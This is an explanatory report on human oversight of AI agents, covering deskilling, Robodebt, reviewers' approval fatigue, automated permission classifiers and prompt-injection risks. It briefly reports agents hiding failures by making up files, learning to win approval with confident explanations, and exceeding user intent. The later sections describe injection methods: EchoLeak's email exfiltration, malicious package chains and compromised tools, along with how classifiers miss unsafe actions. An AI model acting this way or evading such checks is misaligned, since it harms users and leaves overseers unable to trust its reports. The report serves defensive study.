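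| Study and group | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Both studies have weaknesses. The Polish one was observational, and its centres became busier at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre in the UK that the heavier workload could explain the fall (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Checking whether doctors had begun to hurry would require data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is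 when they look for growths. The study has none, as Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The largest falls were at the two centres with the highest initial rates, so some of the change may be regression to the mean. However, the later group included more men, in whom doctors usually find more adenomas, which makes the fall harder to dismiss.

In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors gained months of practice between phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out an effect nearly as large as the Polish one.

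The two results may also both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the tool. That fits the short timescale in Poland, since three months seems too short a time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without AI, which is closer to complacency than to deskilling. If so, the people most at risk are those who keep switching between working with and without AI, such as a clerk who handles only the claims an agent passes on.

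Sánchez concludes that the medical evidence does not establish how large or lasting such harm is. The Norwegian trial, which was not among the nine main studies in that review, gives further reason for caution.

### Do learners fail to acquire skills?

The evidence on beginners is stronger than the evidence on experts, because researchers can randomise beginners more easily, though it mostly covers short periods. In an experiment at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. The engineers with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which reviews this and similar experiments, puts the gap at 0.74 standard deviations and notes that the engineers with AI did not finish significantly faster.

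Screen recordings suggested that how engineers used the assistant affected how much they learned. Those who stayed engaged with the code learned about as much as usual, while those who delegated the work learned less. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who delegated may have been less able or less interested to begin with.

Other trials in the same review had similar results and the same limitation. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised the scores of 211 participants on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. The gain was concentrated among people who had the assistant explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about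 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. AI help therefore seems to damage learning when people let it do the part of the task they are trying to learn, not in general.

How well people can supervise AI-assisted work depends partly on whether they understand what they have submitted. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 programming students who had AI help with 26 who did not. Immediately afterwards, 85% of the unassisted students could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 48% of the assisted students. Two days later, 41% of the assisted students could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the unassisted students. Recalling a line is a narrow test of understanding, and on one task the unassisted students had spent nearly twice as long with their code (11.4 minutes compared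 with 5.9). Still, people who cannot remember the code they submitted are likely to find it harder to explain why it fails.

An employer may not notice that workers' unaided skills are weak while they are using AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. The difference may be because slower solvers asked for help more often. But people consistently did worse alone afterwards than their performance with AI suggested.

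Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, argues that two programmers may produce the same AI-assisted work even though one uses AI to practise more effectively and the other uses it instead of practising. Yao linked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, to the entry lists of elite contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns were consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting the first kind of programmer and excluding the second.

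People may also misjudge their own ability. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) cite research in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident that it was secure. They add that people who know little about programming and build software entirely by conversation may struggle to spot its vulnerabilities. These users have not lost a skill, because they never had it, and most of them would not have built the software without AI.

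### Dependence in everyday use

Experiments like these show little about how far people depend on AI in ordinary life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on everyday use. They used Anthropic's Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering to the extent that it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what a person did next, they mainly rated the potential for each of these effects.

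Severe potential for false beliefs was rare, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds of severe potential were rarer still. Signs that a person had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. In some of these, people regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, because the words did not feel like theirs. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

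The researchers rated dependence separately, on a scale from treating AI as one resource among many, through feeling uncomfortable without it, to being unable to function without it. More dependent users had more conversations with disempowering potential, although this is only a correlation. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that tracks satisfaction would not see a problem. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with moderate or severe disempowering potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed.

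The study provides less evidence about dependence on agents at work. It first filtered out purely technical conversations, and its scale for handing over actions rates help with technical or low-stakes tasks as no risk. Software development made up about 40% of use and had a rate of moderate or severe potential below 1%, but a programmer who could no longer work without Claude might not be counted in that figure. Single conversations also cannot show that someone is delegating slightly more each month.

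### Robodebt

Organisations can come to depend on automation that is far simpler than AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a fixed arithmetic rule, with no learned model or agent, to identify people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits.

The benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held the totals that employers had reported, often one figure for a whole year. The rule spread each total evenly across the fortnights, compared the result with the income the person had declared, and treated any difference as undeclared earnings.

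Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and correctly declares no income for the 13 fortnights spent on benefits. The rule divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats the person as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real test), this produces an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight and a debt of A$5,850, when the person actually owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only when earnings are steady, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

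Before Robodebt, officials used tax data only as a lead. A compliance officer investigated each mismatch and could obtain payroll records from the employer before deciding whether the person owed anything. Under Robodebt, the department instead asked recipients to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find their payslips, it calculated the debt from their average income. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

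When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some may have owed money, but the government could not prove that by using an average.

The error persisted even though government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging of this kind was not consistent with the law. A royal commission reported in 2023 that officials went ahead regardless. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that an average did not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, so no court set a binding precedent, and the department kept using the method on everyone else. The government had also counted the expected savings in its budget. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it conceded a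 test case.

The earlier condition for when a check is worthwhile helps explain this, because the department would have paid for each check, while the person who received the letter bore the cost of a false debt. By then the scheme's targets also depended on the rule, since staff would have had to give up most cases if they had gone back to investigating them individually.

Robodebt shows that an organisation can keep acting on faulty automated decisions for years after people inside it know about the fault, even when the calculation is simple enough to check by hand. Some front-line staff recognised the problem early and objected. The case doesn't show how often AI systems make mistakes, or whether staff defer to them too readily.

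### Does it matter if a skill disappears?

Losing a skill can be harmless. Few people can work out a square root by hand, and calculators have left them better off. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Refusing good tools to keep people in practice also means losing the tools' benefits. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%.

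Calculators are unusually safe to rely on because they give the same correct answer every time, a replacement costs a few pounds, and a rough estimate is enough to catch a mistyped number. An agent that gets 1% of claims wrong, in ways that are hard to predict, has none of these advantages. People still need to know how to do the work themselves, both to notice when the agent has failed and to take over when it does.

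The importance of the first need depends on how often people have to work without the machine, which can be roughly estimated from the colonoscopy figures. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If exposure to AI also lowers doctors' detection by 6 points when they work without it, a hospital detects more overall if it uses AI in more than about 43% of examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the unassisted doctors in such trials had already lost some skill through exposure. If they had lost the full 6 points, the true gain would be only 2.1 points and the threshold would rise to about 74%. On either assumption, a hospital that uses AI in almost every examination loses little from deskilling as long as the tool works.

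However often an organisation uses an automated system, it still needs people who can judge it. Someone has to decide whether to buy the system, whether the latest version is worse, and whether a customer's complaint is right. Judging Robodebt's decisions required people who knew how to calculate a fortnightly entitlement. A second system can do some of the checking, but someone then has to judge that system too.

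Not everyone needs to keep the skill, however. Society manages with few people who can navigate by the stars, and a shop may need only a handful of clerks who can assess a claim from scratch. Keeping those clerks in practice is difficult because their daily work no longer does it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers rotate the people who supervise agents and set up procedures to preserve their expertise. The refund desk could switch its agent off for one day a month and have the clerks settle a sample of that day's claims. This would slow refunds, but the shop would learn how many claims its staff can still handle and how often they get them wrong.

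## Can a human reviewer catch an agent's mistakes?

Human approval is the usual remedy for the risks of full autonomy, but it works only if the reviewer can tell when an action is wrong. Even a clerk who stays in practice can approve a bad refund. Experiments suggest that people usually miss mistakes when an agent shows them one command after another. They do better, though still not well, when they can see what an action would lead to.

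### Why reviewing an agent is hard

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues blame missed mistakes on the way people review agents now, as well as on lost skills. An agent can produce pages of reasoning text, tool calls, results and revised plans for one task, faster than anyone can read them. A manager on the refund desk who sees only "refund £380" would have to check the photo and the order to discover that the customer's kettle cost £38.

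The reviewer is usually also the user. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug has to judge whether each step is safe, keep track of the plan and foresee side effects, but every approval request delays the fix. Most requests are harmless, so approval fatigue soon sets in and the programmer checks them less carefully.

Training could make the problem worse, because developers train models partly on human feedback and some may count an approval as a success. Suppose a tired clerk approves any refund that comes with a short, confident explanation. If the developer trains the agent on those approvals, it learns to write such explanations whether or not the refund is correct. The next clerk then finds it even harder to tell which refunds are correct. This happens whenever approval doesn't depend on correctness, even if nobody intends it. Mitchell and colleagues say this feedback loop is possible,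 but they have evidence only for its separate parts. For example, people prefer chatbots that flatter them, and some agents have hidden failures by making up files.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't do it. Much of their evidence that attention is already failing comes from programmers' own accounts, so a direct test is more useful.

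### What testers did with a dangerous command

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested whether human reviewers would catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a specially built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

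Human testers refused only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier, an automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue would produce this decline. But fatigue within the session can't be the main cause of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the command even near the start. They may have already had a habit of approving prompts without reading them, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened in a test environment. Part of the decline may also reflect differences between testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. Those who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they may be overrepresented among the testers who reached 50 prompts.

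In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. The contrast suggests that people give plans more thought, but they may also reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch.

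Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

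### Weaknesses in the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run for longer. It also designed the test, whose "clearly dangerous" commands may have suited a classifier built to block them. The testers had no stake in the code. A programmer whose own work is at risk might look harder, but would also be in more of a hurry to finish. The sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points, so the doubt is about how well the test represents real work.

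The figures from real sessions are weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and auto mode was still optional at the time. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. Some manual sessions may also have had little review, since nearly half of active command-line users had set a rule that let some commands run without a prompt.

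Differences in flagging could also explain the gap between the two modes' rates. Suppose both modes had the same total number of sessions, and 10 sessions in each did serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out. The model that graded the sessions may also have made mistakes.

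No outside group seems to have repeated the tester study. Simon Willison (2026), an independent programmer and commentator who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepted on his weblog that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks by outsiders.

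### Does better information help?

An approval prompt often leaves out what the reviewer needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

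In one study, 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four designs of approval prompt. The log and the consequence summary contained the same facts, but the summary gave their combined effect in one statement, such as that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. It did not indicate whether the action broke the user's rule.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
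|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original rule and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts with a consequence summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from the summary is uncertain because the adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the summary.

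These volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, but the two groups had different tasks. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were there to judge requests, and half of the requests were unsafe, which would keep most people alert. Their results are probably closer to the best that reviewers can do than to how reviewers perform in everyday work. Careful review also takes time, and at 33 seconds each, 100 requests a day would take 55 minutes.

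Programmers' own reports suggest that many do not spend that time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, so people who were careful with code were not reliably careful with actions. This matters because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

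Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people review agents' actions more closely. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't aware of one. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. People who gave agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the requests they still had to approve. This pattern is the opposite of what a company would want from human approval, though the sample doesn't represent programmers in general and people may misjudge their own habits.

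### Do people and AI do better together?

Even a reviewer who catches some errors may not improve the overall result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, as an approver does, while tasks that involved creating something looked more promising. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better.

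A combination can do worse than the AI alone because reviewers also overturn correct decisions. Suppose an agent is right with probability a, and a reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but wrongly overturns a share w of its correct decisions. Review improves accuracy only if:

(1 − a) × c > a × w

In the diagnosis trial described earlier, GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A system that is right 92% of the time makes 11.5 correct decisions for every error, so to improve accuracy, a reviewer has to be more than 11.5 times as likely to overturn an error as a correct decision. At 99% accuracy, the ratio has to exceed 99. The doctors in that trial scored 76% with GPT-4's help, so they were not using it that selectively.

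The formula treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they rarely are. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 75.8% of unsafe requests and 14.2% of harmless ones when they saw the consequence summary. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe, approving an unsafe request would have to be at least about 190 times as harmful as refusing a harmless one for reviewers with those rates to do more good than harm. Deleting a company's customer database would easily be that harmful, unlike saving a draft in the wrong folder. Real reviewers would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds, since they would not expect half of all requests to be unsafe.

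Newer studies mostly compare people who have AI help with people who don't, so they can't show whether the person adds anything to the AI. The Swedish breast-screening trial described earlier is a successful example. Anthropic's tester study makes it possible to compare the AI alone with the AI plus a person. Testers and auto mode both stopped 137 of the dangerous commands, only auto mode stopped another 800, and only testers stopped another 6. The result of combining them depends on which has the final say.

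| Rule for stopping a command | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| The tester decides | 143 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode decides | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either can stop it | 943 (89.6%) |
| Both must object | 137 (13.0%) |

The last row shows what would happen if people could overrule auto mode and did so as readily as the testers approved commands. People would probably be more careful after a warning, which the testers never saw. But the third row suggests that a person who reviews every command adds very little to a good classifier. Testers helped least where the classifier failed, refusing only 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked.

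### Can a rule requiring oversight do harm?

If reviewers catch few errors, a rule requiring human review can give false assurance. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, made this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), before agents were common. He examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the official who has the final say instead of showing that the algorithm works. When the algorithm fails, that official is easy to blame.

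Under the earlier formula, a shop whose refund desk handles 1,000 claims a day with a 1% error rate and a £500 limit can lose up to £5,000 a day. If the shop assumes that a manager will catch 90% of the errors, it expects to lose at most £500. If the manager catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it can lose up to £4,320. A shop that knew the lower rate might have bought a better agent or set a lower limit.

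Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review. The planted command is the kind of test he has in mind, and approving commands one at a time does badly on it. But his evidence came mainly from algorithms that advise officials, such as risk scores, rather than from agents. Human review can also be worth having for reasons other than accuracy, since someone refused a benefit may want a person to hear their case. That is a good reason to allow appeals, but it does little to justify having an official approve every decision in advance.

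### Which kinds of review have support?

Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human oversight, but they want developers and employers to design it around what people can do. Developers could have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's, or ask them at important moments what assumption their approval rests on. They could also group related actions so that a person reviews a finished piece of work instead of each action separately. Employers could schedule breaks and make sure that nobody reviews work they benefit from.

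They also propose planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches, much as Anthropic's vendor did. If the refund desk planted 20 false claims a month, a clerk who catches 90% of errors would catch about 18 of them and one who catches half would catch about 10, so the shop would soon know which kind of clerk it had. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start focusing on their score. They also call for research on whether their remedies work with agents, because most of them come from studies of other kinds of work.

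The case for reviewing plans is fairly good but indirect. Approving a plan is one decision instead of dozens, it comes before any damage, and the 39% rejection rate shows that people are willing to say no. But the agent may depart from an approved plan when a step fails or when something it reads changes its course, and experienced programmers already trust plans too much. Reviewing the plan works best if the software stops the agent when it departs from the plan. Nobody has tested whether people notice a dangerous step more often in a plan than in a prompt, though the experiment would be easy to run.

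Saving human approval for rare, high-stakes steps makes sense. If an agent asks for approval five times a day, a person can spend several minutes on each request, and the harm prevented may be large enough to justify some wrong refusals. Many programmers also want this. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. But fewer prompts may not be enough, since many testers approved a dangerous command early in a session. The reviewer also needs to see what the action would do, and somebody has to identify the high-stakes steps correctly in advance.

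Some evidence supports reviewing finished work when it is easy to undo. In the same survey, people who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve several sensitive kinds of action without close review, though this may only mean that careful people do both. As agents become more autonomous, approval tends to shift toward finished work anyway. Jha and colleagues describe programmers going from approving individual commands to approving a completed change or a working application. By then a flaw may already have reached systems that other people use. Volume is also a problem, since 69% of the programmers in the survey agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write.

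### What an automated reviewer changes

Anthropic uses the classifier for the many routine actions in between. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post that predates the tester study, explains its design. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, go ahead without review, and so do edits inside the project. Other actions go through a quick filter that errs on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier checks it again more carefully. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve a dangerous action.

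The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic said auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

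Independent researchers found much higher miss rates on harder cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions. Its classifier never examines edits inside the project, which made up over a third of all the actions that changed something, but it also missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did examine. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's. They also ran the test in April, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

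Automated reviewers, like human ones, can't always tell from a command's text what it will do. A command to clear out old files may be harmless in one project and delete the source code in another, because the instructions it runs are in a separate file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that prompts that hid a command's effects contributed to 31 of the 290 problem reports it analysed. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first runs each command in a sealed copy of the project, then shows a reviewing model what changed. On tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, 7.8% ended in harm, compared with 62.7% under auto mode's rules. The 62.7% figure doesn't measure Anthropic's product, because the study ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier. Still, automated reviewers seem to benefit from seeing a command's effects for the same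 reason people do.

When a classifier reviews an agent's actions, users still depend on unchecked decisions, but these are now the classifier's rather than the agent's. Users see what the classifier blocks but may never notice a dangerous action that it allows, so they can't easily tell whether an update has made it worse. Someone still has to sample the allowed actions, plant dangerous ones and decide how many misses are acceptable. At present, that is mostly the company that sells the classifier. The agent and the classifier may also make the same mistakes, especially if one company built both.

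Willison describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. The instructions in a malicious software package tell the agent to use a second package to download some files before running the tests. The second package is also malicious and steals the user's data. Each step looks like normal work to a person or a classifier. He responds by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that less depends on anyone spotting the attack.

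## How can an outsider take control of an agent, and what limits the damage?

An outsider can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, as with the malicious packages in Willison's example. The attacker needs no password and may never contact the user. The newest models resist nearly all such attempts in tests, but testers keep finding some that work. When one does, the damage depends heavily on what the hijacked agent can access.

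### Why agents are exposed

A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. On the refund desk, the stream contains the shop's refund policy, the customer's complaint and the results of earlier tool calls. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the shop's instructions priority, but this does not guarantee that a model will do so. If a customer writes part of a complaint to look like a message from the shop's manager, the model may follow it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page or an email.

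Databases once had a similar weakness, because text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers largely fixed it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Today's language models have no equally dependable way to separate instructions from the other text they process.

Injected instructions can make an agent take a bad action, not just give a bad answer as a chatbot might. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance, issued by six agencies, points out that every component of an agent widens its attack surface. A search tool brings in text from strangers, and stored credentials let the agent act inside the user's accounts. Memory that lasts between sessions can preserve an injected instruction after the original message is gone. Other agents may also accept a hijacked agent's output without checking it.

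Jha and colleagues, who reviewed 142 studies on the security of AI-assisted programming, analyse threats in terms of information, authority and autonomy. Information is everything that influences the model, including project files, error messages and stored notes, and an attacker takes control of the agent through it. Authority is what the agent may do, which limits the harm an attacker can cause. Autonomy affects whether anyone sees an action before the agent takes it.

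### Weaknesses that attackers combine

The agencies' examples of excessive privilege include a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The extra access increases what an attacker gains, though it may not help the attacker get in.

A confused deputy is a trusted program that uses its own authority for someone who has no right to it. In one of the agencies' examples, a company has an agent that installs software updates on all its devices. An employee outside the IT department openly asks it to install a security patch and clear the firewall's logs. The agent does both, because its own permissions allow them and nothing checks the employee's. Indirect prompt injection can let the writer of an email or web page misuse an agent's permissions in the same way.

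Attackers can also reach an agent through tools made by other companies. Many agents connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard released in November 2024. A tool returns text to the model, so anyone who compromises the tool can use it to send the agent instructions. An attacker can also publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's. The agencies warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, which gives the attacker some influence over the choice.

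When agents work together, an outsider who controls one can gain control of others. Suppose the refund agent sends summaries to a second agent that keeps the shop's accounts. If a summary repeats an instruction hidden in a customer's complaint, the instruction appears to come from inside the shop, so the second agent may be more likely to follow it. The shop's staff may also find the instruction harder to trace, because the accounts agent never read the complaint.

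### The purchasing agent, stage by stage

Several of these weaknesses appear together in the agencies' example of a purchasing agent, which approves purchases and deals with suppliers by itself.

| Stage | What happens | Could a person have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | To save time, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its finance, email and contract systems, and checks its permissions only once | Yes, by removing access the agent didn't need |
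| Routine use | Other agents come to rely on its output and trust its actions | Partly, by making them verify important requests |
| Break-in | An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses | Probably not, since staff would see nothing unusual |
| Misuse | The attacker sends carefully worded requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert | Yes, by reviewing each change and payment before it took effect |
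| Aftermath | The logs show normal actions by a trusted agent, which delays detection | No, but an earlier audit could limit further losses |

The last column is an inference, because the agencies don't say where in this example a person should have stepped in. Elsewhere they recommend human approval for high-impact actions, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need it. If the agent made that decision, an attacker who controlled it could make it skip approval.

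The misuse stage is the last chance to prevent a loss, but an approver would need more than the agent's own description. "Pay invoice 4417" looks routine, but the approver would have reason to question it if the screen also showed that the supplier's bank account changed an hour ago. Phoning the supplier on a number from an old contract would be better still, because the attacker probably controls neither the number nor the person who answers. An organisation that makes hundreds of payments a day could not phone about each one, so it would have to limit these calls to new accounts and large sums.

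Reviewing the agent's access at the start could have limited the damage. If the agent had only been able to draft contract changes and submit payments to existing accounts, the attacker would have gained much less from the same break-in, even with an inattentive approver.

### EchoLeak

The purchasing agent is hypothetical, but researchers have found related flaws in real products. In June 2025, Aim Security published an account of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails and files. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material, follow the instructions and put some of that material into a web address. The employee's software would then load the address automatically, sending the material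 to the attacker.

The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is therefore evidence only that such a theft was possible.

The attack required very little autonomy from Copilot. It needed only Copilot's access to private files and one way for data to leave that Microsoft's protections failed to cover. An approval prompt for emails and file changes would not have helped, because the attack involved neither.

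### How often do attacks succeed?

Much of the evidence comes from red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its developer's consent to find its weaknesses. The security company Gray Swan ran a large public red-teaming competition in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts worked, and participants got every model to commit every type of violation they tried. Attacks through material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed directly.

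The next competition focused on indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped plan the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that participants broke every model at least once, but that success rates differed sharply and were not consistently related to the models' ability.

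The fall from 27.1% to 3% does not measure progress, because the first figure is the success rate per session, in which a participant could try repeatedly, and the second is the rate per attempt. In the first competition, about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, including direct attacks. Attackers also faced a harder task in the later competition, because in nearly all its scenarios the agent's final reply had to conceal the attack.

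The success rates reported by Dziemian and colleagues are probably higher than real attackers would achieve with a single message, because participants could see the conversation up to the point where their text appeared and knew which action to aim for. The researchers therefore regard their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt to an agent's replies over several turns.

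The rates also leave out many attacks that worked but left a visible sign. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the concealment and other criteria in roughly half of those. A user who reads only the agent's closing summary is unlikely to notice the concealed attacks. The action record might reveal them, but few people read it after a task that seems to have gone well.

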